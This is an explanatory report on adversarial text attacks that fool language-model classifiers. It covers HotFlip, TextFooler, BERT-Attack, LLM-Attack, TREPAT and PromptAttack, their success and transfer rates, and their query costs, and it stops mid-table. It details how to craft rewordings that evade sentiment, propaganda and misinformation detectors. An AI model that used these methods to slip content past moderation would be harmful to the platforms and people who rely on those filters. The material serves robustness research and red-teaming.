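# Adversarial text written by language models: how it is produced, why it transfers between models, and how in-context examples affect it

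## What adversarial text is and how attacks on it are measured

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered so that a language model misjudges it, even though the correct answer has not changed. The alteration may be a typo, a swapped synonym or a paraphrase of the whole sentence. People can write such text by hand, search programs can assemble it word by word, and large language models can write it on request. Researchers produce it to find weaknesses in classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. Sometimes they also add it to the training data so that the next version of the classifier resists it better. Later systems have this weakness too. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still assumes that language models are vulnerable to such inputs, and extends the concern to systems that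 rank search results or judge whether a passage is relevant.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After further training on reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When an attack program changed "film" to "films", BERT classified the review as positive. The new sentence is a little clumsy but still clearly negative.

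An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a model mislabels it, even though its correct label is still the same. Let f be the model, x the original text, y its correct label and x′ the reworded text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, and y is still the correct label of x′. A computer can quickly check the first two conditions, but the third usually takes a human reader to check because it depends on what x′ means.

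*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, sets further requirements. Human readers should give the reworded text the same label as the original, and the text should keep its meaning and be natural, grammatical English. The paper's formal condition is looser. It requires only that the model's answer change and that a similarity score stay above a threshold, so a review that the model got wrong at first and right after the rewording would qualify. Morris and colleagues exclude such cases by starting only from texts that the model classifies correctly.

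An edit that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label too, but not always, so whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running but not that a girl is, so replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct label. The same swap in a film review would not change the verdict on the film.

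### Why text differs from images

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change thousands of them by tiny amounts at once. The result looks identical to the original, so the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

None of this carries over to words, because they are discrete. No word lies one per cent of the way from "film" to "movie". Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give this as the reason researchers could not simply apply the image methods to text. An attack on text has to swap, insert or delete whole characters or words, and two different strings are never indistinguishable, as Morris and colleagues point out. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*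 (2021) notes that even slight changes to individual characters easily break a sentence's grammar, whereas a comparable change to an image would barely affect its quality.

An attacker therefore cannot hide a change to a text and has to choose one that should not affect the correct answer. This is a much weaker guarantee than hiding the change, because a visible edit can alter the meaning. If an attack deletes "not" from a review, for example, the classifier's new answer may be correct. An attack that does this often enough will look very effective without having fooled the classifier. Studies guard against this by measuring fidelity, which is how closely the new text keeps the original's meaning, though the measures are open to dispute.

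### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much they require the attacker to know. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, distinguish four situations.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the most access, including the model's architecture and weights (the numbers set during training). A gradient attack uses derivatives computed from these to choose changes to the text. Zang and colleagues consider this setting unrealistic outside the laboratory because outsiders hardly ever know a deployed system's architecture.

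More often the attacker can only send texts to the model and see its replies. If a reply includes probabilities, say 0.93 for "negative", the attacker can replace a word with a synonym and keep the change if that probability drops, say to 0.80. This is a search attack, and its efficiency is measured by the number of queries, or requests, it sends to the model. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews that averaged 215 words. Zang and colleagues cite another attack that needed more than 2,000 per adversarial example.

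Many services return only the label. An edit that lowers the hidden probability from 0.93 to 0.51 then looks the same as one that does nothing, so the search has little to guide it. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) presents an attack designed for this setting. Zang and colleagues first trained their attack on a stand-in model whose probabilities they could see, then used what it had learned as the starting point against the model that gave only labels.

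Finally, the attacker may know nothing about the target and be unable to query it. In 2020, Zang and colleagues called such attacks blind and judged most of their success rates unsatisfactory. They were considering attacks that used random typos, distracting sentences or the paraphrasing systems of the time, not rewordings by a modern language model.

An attacker who cannot inspect one model may have full access to another, write texts that fool that second model, and try them on the first. We therefore distinguish three roles. The attacker model is the language model that writes the adversarial text. The source model is the one whose answers the attacker used to make or select that text. The target model is the one the attacker means to fool. One system can fill all three roles. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, for example, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write rewordings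 that GPT-3.5 itself then misclassified.

### Attack success rate and transfer rate

The standard measure of an attack is its success rate:

attack success rate = (texts the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) ÷ (texts the model classified correctly before the attack)

Xu and colleagues use this formula and credit it to *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a benchmark of adversarial texts. The 2021 paper puts the division inside the sum over texts, which would mean dividing by zero for every text the model initially got wrong. Xu and colleagues avoid this by summing the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

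A second measure asks how well texts that work on one model work on another:

transfer rate = (texts that fool the source model and also fool the target) ÷ (texts that fool the source model and whose originals the target classified correctly)

As before, a text can fool the target only if the target classified its original correctly. An example with ten invented film reviews shows the arithmetic.

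| Review | Source, original | Source, reworded | Target, original | Target, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right | right |
| 8 | right | right | right | wrong |
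| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The source model classified reviews 1 to 8 correctly before the rewording and got six of them wrong afterwards, so the attack success rate is 6/8, or 75%. The rate excludes reviews 9 and 10 because the model had misclassified the originals. Counting every wrong answer across all ten texts would overstate the rate as 80%. The gap is small here but grows as the model gets worse. On a classifier with 70% accuracy, an attack that edited nothing would score 30% if all errors counted, instead of 0%.

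The success rate can also be calculated from accuracies, as long as the attack does not turn wrong answers into right ones. The source model's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and dividing the 60-point drop by the starting 80 again gives 75%. This calculation is useful when a paper's wording is unclear. Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which sounds like all wrong answers divided by all texts. But on one entailment dataset, where the accuracy of a model called InferSent fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, they report a success rate of 95.8%. That matches the drop divided by the starting accuracy, whereas dividing all wrong answers by all texts would have given 96.5%.

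The transfer rate is based on the six reviews that fooled the source model. The target model had classified five of the originals correctly, and the rewording made it err on two of those, reviews 1 and 2, so the transfer rate is 2/5, or 40%. Review 6 is excluded because the target had already misclassified the original.

Published figures often omit this last precaution. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source and Q is the number of those that the target also gets wrong. For the table, this gives 3/6, or 50%, with review 6 included. A result in the TextFooler paper shows how much this can matter. Jin and colleagues took reworded IMDb film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, an older and simpler kind of classifier, and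 gave them to BERT, which got 9.8% of them wrong. Most of those errors may not be transfer, because BERT also got 9.1% of the original reviews wrong. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the share of real transfer, since the two samples differ and the reviews that the convolutional network first got right may well be easier. Without BERT's answers on the matching originals, that share remains unknown.

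The attack success rate of the whole batch on the target is a third, similar measure. The target classified eight originals correctly and misclassified three of them after the rewording, a rate of 37.5%. This includes review 8, which did not fool the source. Xu and colleagues report transfer as a success rate on the target, so their figures for Llama 2, a model from Meta, are not transfer rates in the sense used here. Averaged over their tasks, the texts made with GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 48% on GPT-3.5 and of 65% and 74% on two versions of Llama 2.

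Even a clean transfer rate reflects both how much the models have in common and how easily any attack misleads the target. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, found that transfer is not symmetric. On news articles, texts written against LSTM networks, an older design that processes words in sequence, misled BERT-family models 19% of the time, while texts written against BERT-family models misled LSTMs 36% of the time. To separate the two causes, they trained each target twice from different random starting points and used the transfer rate between the two copies as a base rate. In their illustration, texts written against model C mislead model A 70% of the time and model B only 50%, but the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. Relative to these base rates, the attack transfers better to B.

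Attacks are also hard to compare because success rates depend on which rewordings the experimenter accepts. Xu and colleagues restore the original text whenever a rewording fails their fidelity check and count it as a failure, so a stricter check lowers the success rate even when the model is unchanged. Morris and colleagues found that different acceptance rules explained a published ranking. TextFooler had appeared to beat an older attack that used a genetic algorithm, but it had used looser limits on word swaps. With equal limits, the older attack's search succeeded more often.

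Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the problem is general in red teaming, the practice of attacking AI systems to find their faults. They write that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements with low validity. Their running example is jailbreaking, where the attacker wants a model to produce something it should refuse. Jailbreaking has no correct label to preserve, but their question about when two success rates are comparable applies equally to film reviews.

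### Examples in the attacker's prompt

A language model continues the text it receives. If a prompt contains five film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a sixth with no label, the model will usually label the sixth in the same format. This is called in-context learning. The model imitates the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, so the effect disappears when the next prompt leaves them out.

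The same mechanism can guide a model in writing adversarial text. Each example in the prompt then pairs an original sentence with a reworded version, and the prompt asks the attacker model to reword a new sentence in the same way. Xu and colleagues used five such pairs for each kind of edit. This report examines the choice of these in-context examples. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of attack, which corrupts the labelled examples in the victim model's own prompt and leaves the input unchanged.

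When the attacker's prompt contains examples, the target still receives only the finished text. This holds even when one model does both jobs, as GPT-3.5 did for Xu and colleagues, because the writing and the classifying happen in separate prompts and only the writing prompt contains the example pairs. A researcher can therefore change the examples while keeping the originals, the target and the fidelity check fixed, and measure the effect with the same two rates.

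## Word-by-word search, and language models that supply its proposals

An attack that edits a text must generate possible edits and identify which ones push the model towards a wrong answer. Older attacks do both by calculation or trial and error. Later ones get their edits from a language model, and comparing the two kinds shows how much the language model helps.

### Choosing a swap from the gradient

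An attacker who has the model's weights can replace most of the trial and error with a calculation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for text. The method builds on how a classifier receives each word, as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. Swapping word a for word b moves the 1 from a's place to b's.

Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. For each position i in the text and each word b in the vocabulary, the derivative ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) measures how fast the loss would rise if someone increased entry b at that position by a tiny amount. The estimated effect of the whole swap is then a subtraction:

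rise in loss from swapping a for b at position i ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

Suppose a negative review contains the word "dull", and the derivatives of the loss at that position are −0.4 for "dull", 0.1 for "slow" and 0.9 for "gentle". Swapping in "slow" should raise the loss by about 0.5, and "gentle" by about 1.3. HotFlip estimates this change for every possible replacement at every position, then picks the swap with the largest increase.

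A 20-word review and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow nearly 600,000 single-word swaps, and measuring the effect of each one exactly would take as many runs of the model. HotFlip estimates all the effects from one forward run, which computes the loss, and one backward run, which computes all the derivatives. These estimates are less accurate because the formula assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable for a tiny change to the input, but replacing a word is a larger change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the derivatives after each swap before it chooses the next.

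The attack needs the model's internals because the backward run works back from the loss through every layer, using each layer's weights. An outsider who can only send texts cannot get the same numbers by experiment, because words are discrete and can only be swapped whole.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads characters and sorts news into four topics. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. Human readers can correct typos as they read, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

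Replacing whole words was much harder. The formula allows "good" to be replaced with "bad", so the experimenters added rules. The two words had to lie close together in a space of word meanings and share a part of speech, and very common words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples from a set of film reviews, 2% of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review. *OutFlip* (2021) builds the same kind of rules into the formula, so it searches for the largest rise only among words that pass them. With either method, a good estimate of which swap would disrupt the classifier most is of little use if hardly any acceptable swap disrupts it enough to change its label.

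### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the search attack by Jin and colleagues, needs only the probabilities that the target model returns, not its derivatives. It starts by finding which words most affect those probabilities.

TextFooler deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the target model and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a classifier gives the correct label, "negative", a probability of 0.93 for the full review and 0.61 once "dull" is deleted, then the importance of "dull" is 0.93 − 0.61 = 0.32. When a deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old one's. With two classes, a drop from 0.93 to 0.40 would count as 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06. TextFooler then sorts the words by this score and discards very common ones, because replacing them would make the text ungrammatical.

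Starting with the most important word, TextFooler then finds up to 50 near neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. This set came from work on telling synonyms from antonyms. A candidate must have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word and the same part of speech. TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate program to score how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one, and discards candidates that score below a threshold.

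The target then classifies the remaining sentences. If it mislabels any, TextFooler returns the mislabeled sentence closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowered the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The sentence check matters because the synonym lists are noisy. Without it, TextFooler replaced "place" with "mise" in one review and "expressive" with "diction" in another. Even with the check, some bad swaps got through, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" to produce "testify the ransom money".

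The ranking matters even more. To test it, Jin and colleagues attacked BERT again, changing the same share of words but choosing them at random instead of by rank. On short film reviews, the ranked attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while the random attack cut it only to 68.3%. Without the ranking, the attack's success rate fell from about 87% to about 21%.

### What the search costs

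The number of queries is easy to estimate. Take a 20-word review in which the attack works on four words and tries 50 candidates for each. It needs 1 query for the original text, 20 for the deletions and 4 × 50 = 200 for the candidates:

1 + 20 + 200 = 221 queries

The measured average of 166 for reviews of this length is lower, as expected, because the filters remove many candidates before they reach the target and the search stops as soon as the label flips.

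Longer texts take more queries to attack. Ranking the words takes one query per word, plus one for the original text, before the attack changes anything. The table compares this minimum with the average total queries that Jin and colleagues measured for TextFooler against BERT.

| Texts | Average words | Queries before the first edit | Average queries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 21 | 166 |
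| News summaries | 43 | 44 | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 153 | 827 |
| IMDb film reviews | 215 | 216 | 1,134 |
| Full news articles | 885 | 886 | 4,403 |

Ranking accounts for only 12 to 20% of the total queries, but it comes first. On a text of 50 words or more, an attacker limited to 50 queries will run out while still deleting words to rank them.

Word-by-word search can still take hundreds of queries against newer models. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran a similar attack on Meta's Llama 3 with IMDb reviews. It succeeded on 98% of them and needed an average of 430 queries per success. They also tried a shortcut that deletes whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then ranks only the words in that sentence. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this reduced the average from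 425 queries to 362, or 15%. (Their headline saving of up to 25.82% comes with an example that starts from 484 queries, which is the figure for a different shortcut that does worse than plain ranking.) The sentence shortcut saved no queries against Llama 3, where its variants needed between 436 and 459.

Some recent attacks work with a fixed number of queries and without the target's probabilities. *LBA* (2026) defines its task as finding the best adversarial text within a given number of queries when the target returns only a label. *PivotAttack* (2026) works under similar limits. For each word it changes, it picks the replacement that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, which requires no queries to the target. Both attacks still replace words with synonyms, and *PivotAttack* takes them from the same word vectors that TextFooler used in 2019.

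### Letting a language model suggest the words

A synonym list ignores context, so it gives the same substitutes for "shows" whether the sentence is about a cinema or a ransom. BERT can suggest words that fit the sentence, because it was trained largely to predict missing words from the surrounding text. An attack can hide a word, have BERT predict it, and use the predictions as candidate replacements.

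*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks of this type with TextFooler. On news summaries, BERT-Attack changed 7.9% of the text, compared with 23.3% for TextFooler, and its sentences were much more fluent by an automatic measure. It also succeeded more often (63.4% against 56.1%). On Yelp reviews, TextFooler succeeded more often (77.0% against 71.8%). BERT's suggestions therefore allowed smaller and more fluent edits but did not reliably fool the target more often.

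Liu and colleagues then improved how the attack searches among edited texts. They kept the editing operations of an earlier system, in which a relative of BERT replaces, inserts or merges words. Most earlier attacks used a greedy search, which keeps only the best text after each round. Liu and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps several, so a text that ranks second after one edit can still rank first after another.

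They also changed how the search picks the best edit when there are three or more classes. Suppose one edit leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.40 and two rivals at 0.30 each, while another leaves the correct label at 0.44 and one rival at 0.43. A greedy attack based only on the correct label's probability would select the first edit, even though the second brings the text much closer to being misclassified. With both changes, Liu and colleagues reported attack success rates up to 19.5% higher than the best earlier attacks. A better search can therefore raise the success rate even when the source of the proposals stays the same.

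BERT cannot be relied on to preserve meaning, because a word that fits the gap may not be a synonym of the original. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) describe a case in which BERT-Attack tried 26 rewordings of a sentence before one fooled a propaganda detector by replacing "Despite" with "Given". They count this as a small change in meaning, but it turns an obstacle into a reason. In a film review, such a substitution can reverse the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gap equally well.

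### LLM-Attack: synonyms on request

A larger language model can take instructions, so an attacker can ask it for synonyms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build LLM-Attack, which they presented in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*. They believed it was the first attack to use a large language model for adversarial text.

LLM-Attack follows TextFooler's framework, but when ranking words by importance, it replaces each word with a marker for an unknown word instead of deleting it. It may change at most 40% of the words. For each word to be replaced, it gives the whole sentence to ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese commercial model, and requests 15 synonyms that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar, listed from closest to least close. The prompt contains no worked examples. LLM-Attack then applies the usual filters and also bars changes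 to pronouns and names, because earlier attacks had sometimes changed a film's title.

For the 20-word review with four attacked words, this comes to at most 1 + 20 + 4 × 15 = 81 queries to the target, instead of 221. This total excludes the four requests to ChatGLM-Pro. The reduction comes entirely from the shorter lists.

Wang and colleagues tested LLM-Attack against BERT on 500 reviews each from MR (short film reviews), IMDb and Yelp. They compared it with TextFooler and BAE, which also uses BERT to suggest words. They ran each of these two attacks twice, once with its own rules and once with LLM-Attack's stricter rules.

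| Attack success rate on BERT | MR | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, own rules | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| BAE, own rules | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's rules | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's rules | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

The stricter rules have a bigger effect than the source of the synonyms. They cut TextFooler's success on short reviews by about two thirds. When all three attacks follow these rules, ChatGLM-Pro's suggestions clearly beat BERT's, but TextFooler's old synonym vectors still beat both on every dataset.

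That result may slightly favor TextFooler. One of the rules limits how far apart two words' vectors may be, and TextFooler already uses that kind of distance to pick its candidates. TextFooler also normally considers up to 50 candidates per word, while LLM-Attack had 15. Even so, these figures give no evidence that a large language model finds more successful swaps than a good synonym list does.

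The evidence in favor of LLM-Attack comes from human readers. Two evaluators judged successful adversarial texts from LLM-Attack, TextFooler and BAE, all made under the same rules. Their labels matched the correct ones 89.1% of the time for LLM-Attack, 78.3% for TextFooler and 77.2% for BAE, compared with 90.2% for the unaltered reviews. They suspected that a computer had altered the text in 13.0% of cases for LLM-Attack, 56.5% for TextFooler and 39.1% for BAE.

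These differences are large, but the sample was probably small. All seven percentages are whole multiples of 1/92, which would fit two people judging 46 texts per attack. If so, 82 of the 92 judgements gave the correct label for LLM-Attack, compared with 72 for TextFooler.

The paper's showcase example also leaves some room for doubt. In the original, a patient viewer will "be rewarded with some fine acting". BAE changed "fine" to "bad", which reverses the meaning. LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged". Both evaluators preferred this version, which keeps the meaning, but its wording is unnatural.

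### TREPAT: whole phrases, tested piece by piece

LLM-Attack still works one word at a time and has to rank the words first. TREPAT, the attack presented in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), drops both restrictions. It has a language model rephrase whole stretches of text, then tests each change separately.

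TREPAT first splits the text into sentences and, where they are long, into phrases, because small language models tend to lose content when they rephrase long sentences. The attacker model returns five rephrasings of each fragment. Most of these change too much at once to make good adversarial examples, so TREPAT compares each one with the original and breaks it into separate changes. The paper's example begins with the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." The rephrasing differed from it in three places:

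- "rise of" became "surge in"
- "is resulting in" became "has caused"
- "discontent" became "unease"

Two of the three changes involve several words, so an attack that swaps single words could not have made them. TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, because these often result from the model moving text elsewhere in the sentence. It also discards changes that would replace more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text.

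Each change can be applied or left out, so three changes can produce seven different rewordings and thirty can produce more than a billion. TREPAT therefore uses a beam search. It sends the target texts that each contain a single change, keeps the five that most reduce the probability of the original label, adds further changes to those and repeats. If it runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best text found so far and the search continues from there.

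The tests used BODEGA, which Przybyła and colleagues had introduced in their earlier study as a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. Its four tasks are spotting propaganda in single sentences, checking a claim against evidence, recognising rumours in Twitter threads and recognising strongly partisan news articles. Each task has about 400 texts for testing attacks. The attacks targeted four models for each task: an older recurrent network, BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

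Each attack could send at most 50 queries per text. Przybyła and colleagues chose this limit because estimates of how many posts a social media user may submit in a day range from 10 to 100.

Before the main test, Przybyła and colleagues compared attacker models and prompts on separate texts. Their score, also from BODEGA, multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure whether the label changed, how similar the meaning is to the original and how similar the spelling is. Six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters did about equally well. The smallest, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, had the best score on rumours and on news articles. They chose the 7-billion-parameter OLMo because its developers publish more about how they made it.

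The choice of prompt made a modest difference. The six prompts asked the model to rephrase, paraphrase, simplify or change the text, or to make it more formal or less formal, and none included worked examples. Asking for a less formal version worked best for propaganda, fact-checking and news, where the originals are journalistic or encyclopaedic. Asking for a more formal version worked best for Twitter threads. In each case the best prompt moved the text away from its usual style, and scores for similarity of meaning hardly changed. These prompts may have worked best because the classifiers rely partly on style, though the experiment did not test this directly.

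### Why long articles make the difference

The main comparison was between two versions of TREPAT and older attacks. One version applies the small changes as described above, and a simpler version sends the rephrasings to the target without breaking them up. The older attacks were BERT-Attack, a beam-search attack called BeamAttack, and a modified BERT-Attack that skips the ranking and takes the words in random order. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed when the target was BERT. This is close to an attack success rate, but it also counts changes from a wrong label to the right one.

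| Task (average words) | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24) | 34.6% | 34.6% | 24.0% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Fact-checking (41) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours (320) | 5.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| News articles (709) | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

The zeros for news articles follow from the query counts. BERT-Attack ranks words in much the same way as TextFooler, so a 709-word article needs about 710 queries before the first edit. After 50 queries, the attack has examined about 7% of the words and changed none.

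The middle rows show that ranking is worth the queries it uses when an attacker has enough of them. In fact-checking, BERT-Attack has only about eight queries left for edits after ranking the words of the average text, yet it changes almost twice as many labels as the random version, which can use all its queries for edits.

TREPAT avoids this problem because its attacker model can rephrase every sentence in an article without querying the target, so even the first query tests an actual edit. A single query can also test a change to several words or, in the simpler version of TREPAT, a whole new sentence. Such a change leaves most of a long article intact, so the overall similarity stays high. Against BERT, TREPAT's combined BODEGA score was higher than that of the best older attack by 0.19 on news articles, 0.15 on fact-checking and 0.09 on rumours. The best scores were equal on propaganda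 sentences, which are short enough for their words to be ranked within the query limit.

But the language model does not account for all of that gain, since leaving out the ranking raised BERT-Attack's success rate on news articles from 0% to 11%. Against the smaller Gemma model, this random attack changed 27.8% of the labels, more than either version of TREPAT (22.5% and 15.0%). Against the larger one, it changed 20.0%, between TREPAT's 23.3% and 12.8%. In these cases, TREPAT's successful texts preserved the meaning better, scoring above 0.9, while the random attack's scored below 0.7. Two linguists who compared samples without knowing which attack had made them also preferred TREPAT's for preserving the meaning. Across all four tasks and four targets, one of the two TREPAT versions had the best combined score in 15 of 16 cases, counting one tie.

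One version of TREPAT sends whole rephrasings, and the other tests the changes in them one at a time. Sending whole rephrasings flips more labels with fewer queries, but on propaganda sentences their average score for preserving meaning was only 0.54. Testing the changes one at a time raised that score to 0.71, because the search can stop as soon as enough changes are in place to flip the label. It also reduced the share of labels flipped from 56.3% to 38.7%.

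The ranking of the attacks also depends on the query limit. TREPAT led at 10, 50 and 100 queries, but at 250 the advantage of attacks designed for unlimited queries, such as BeamAttack, began to show. Przybyła and colleagues adapted BERT-Attack to low query limits but found no equally simple way to adapt BeamAttack, so a better-tuned competitor might narrow TREPAT's lead. TREPAT also needs the target's probabilities, which a social media user would not normally see. The researchers kept this requirement partly to make the method more useful to people who run content filters than to people who want to evade them.

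### Proposing and deciding

In both systems, the language model proposes the edits. In LLM-Attack, it replaces only the synonym list, and the target's probabilities still determine which words to attack and which replacements to keep. In TREPAT, the language model also limits where edits can be made, because the search can only use places that some rephrasing has altered. It receives no direct feedback from the target, only indirect feedback when a new round of rephrasing starts from the best text so far.

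The search still selects which edits to keep, so it can discard the language model's poor suggestions as long as some are good. This may be why a model with 1 billion parameters did as well in TREPAT as one with 9 billion. The search is also why both attacks still need dozens of queries for a typical text. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu and colleagues dropped the search and had the language model write the finished adversarial text from a single instruction.

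## PromptAttack: one instruction, no search

Xu and colleagues call their method PromptAttack. In their main experiments, the attacker model and the target are the same model.

### What the prompt contains

The prompt has three parts. The first is the original text with its correct label, for instance a sentence from a film review and the word "negative". The second is the aim, which is to write a new sentence that means the same as the original but that a classifier will label differently. If the task has more than two labels, any wrong one will do. The third is an instruction to make one particular kind of edit and output only the new sentence.

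Xu and colleagues wrote nine versions of the third part, one for each kind of edit.

| Level | Edits |
|---|---|
| Characters | misspell up to two words; change up to two letters; add up to two characters at the end |
| Words | replace up to two words with synonyms; delete up to two words that add nothing to the meaning; add up to two neutral words |
| Sentence | add a meaningless user name at the end; paraphrase; change the sentence structure |

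Several of these edits imitate older attacks. The synonym edit, for example, follows TextFooler and BERT-Attack. But those programs first measured which words affected the target most, while PromptAttack lets the attacker model choose the words without such measurements or any feedback on whether its rewording worked.

In one case, the original was a negative review whose author had enjoyed only the moment when the credits rolled and the audience could leave. GPT-3.5 was instructed to add up to two characters at the end. It added ":)" and then classified the review as positive.

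### The filter and the best of nine

A model may not follow its instructions, so a filter checks each rewording. The character and word edits may change at most 15% of the words. All nine edits must also meet thresholds of about 0.93 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A rewording that fails either check counts as a failed attempt.

The 15% limit is tight for short texts. Two changed words are 14.3% of a 14-word sentence but 15.4% of a 13-word one. In a sentence of 13 words or fewer, the attacker model can follow its instructions exactly, change two words and still exceed the limit.

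In its full form, which Xu and colleagues call an ensemble, PromptAttack tries all nine edits on each text. The attack succeeds if at least one rewording passes the filter and fools the target. If several do, PromptAttack picks the one most similar to the original.

The ensemble matters because each edit is weak by itself. Against GPT-3.5, without examples in the prompt, average success rates for single edits ranged from 3.2% for synonyms to 14.6% for changed letters, while the ensemble reached 42.5%. If the nine edits succeeded independently, their combined rate would be about 60%, so their successes must overlap on texts that several edits could flip. More than half of the texts withstood all nine edits.

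### Nineteen requests

The number of requests follows from the procedure. The attacker needs one request to check that the target classifies the original correctly, nine to obtain the rewordings and up to nine to classify them:

1 + 9 + 9 = 19 requests

A single edit takes three queries. TextFooler averaged 166 for short film reviews and 1,134 for IMDb reviews. PromptAttack doesn't test words one by one, so its total doesn't depend on the length of the text. The total can also be lower than 19, because the filter runs on the attacker's own computer and rewordings that fail it don't need to be classified.

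PromptAttack also needs only labels from the target, not probabilities. The nine rewordings don't depend on each other, so an attacker can request them all at once. A search has to wait for the result of one edit before building on that edit.

Xu and colleagues estimate that PromptAttack takes 2 seconds per text against GPT-3.5, compared with 50 seconds for AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of adversarial texts, and 330 for AdvGLUE++, a later set. These times are hard to compare because the PromptAttack figure doesn't account for the hardware OpenAI used to answer, while the other two are for graphics cards the experimenters controlled. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ also had to be made only once, and anyone can then try them on any number of models.

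### Results on the GLUE tasks

GLUE is a collection of tests of language understanding. Xu and colleagues used five of its tasks:

- SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same
- MNLI and RTE, which are both tests of textual entailment
- QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question

MNLI comes in two versions, so there are six sets of results. In tasks with two texts, the attack rewrote only one of them.

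Xu and colleagues attacked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They averaged their results over different wordings of the classification prompt, some of which included labelled sample texts to help the target model classify. Those samples are separate from the in-context examples in the attacker's prompt.

The paper compares PromptAttack with the two ready-made sets, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. AdvGLUE contains texts that older attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, produced against BERT and related models. AdvGLUE++ comes from character and word attacks on the open chat models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six sets of results.

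| | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 37.58% | 40.76% | 25.51% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 9.77% | 10.36% | 6.64% |
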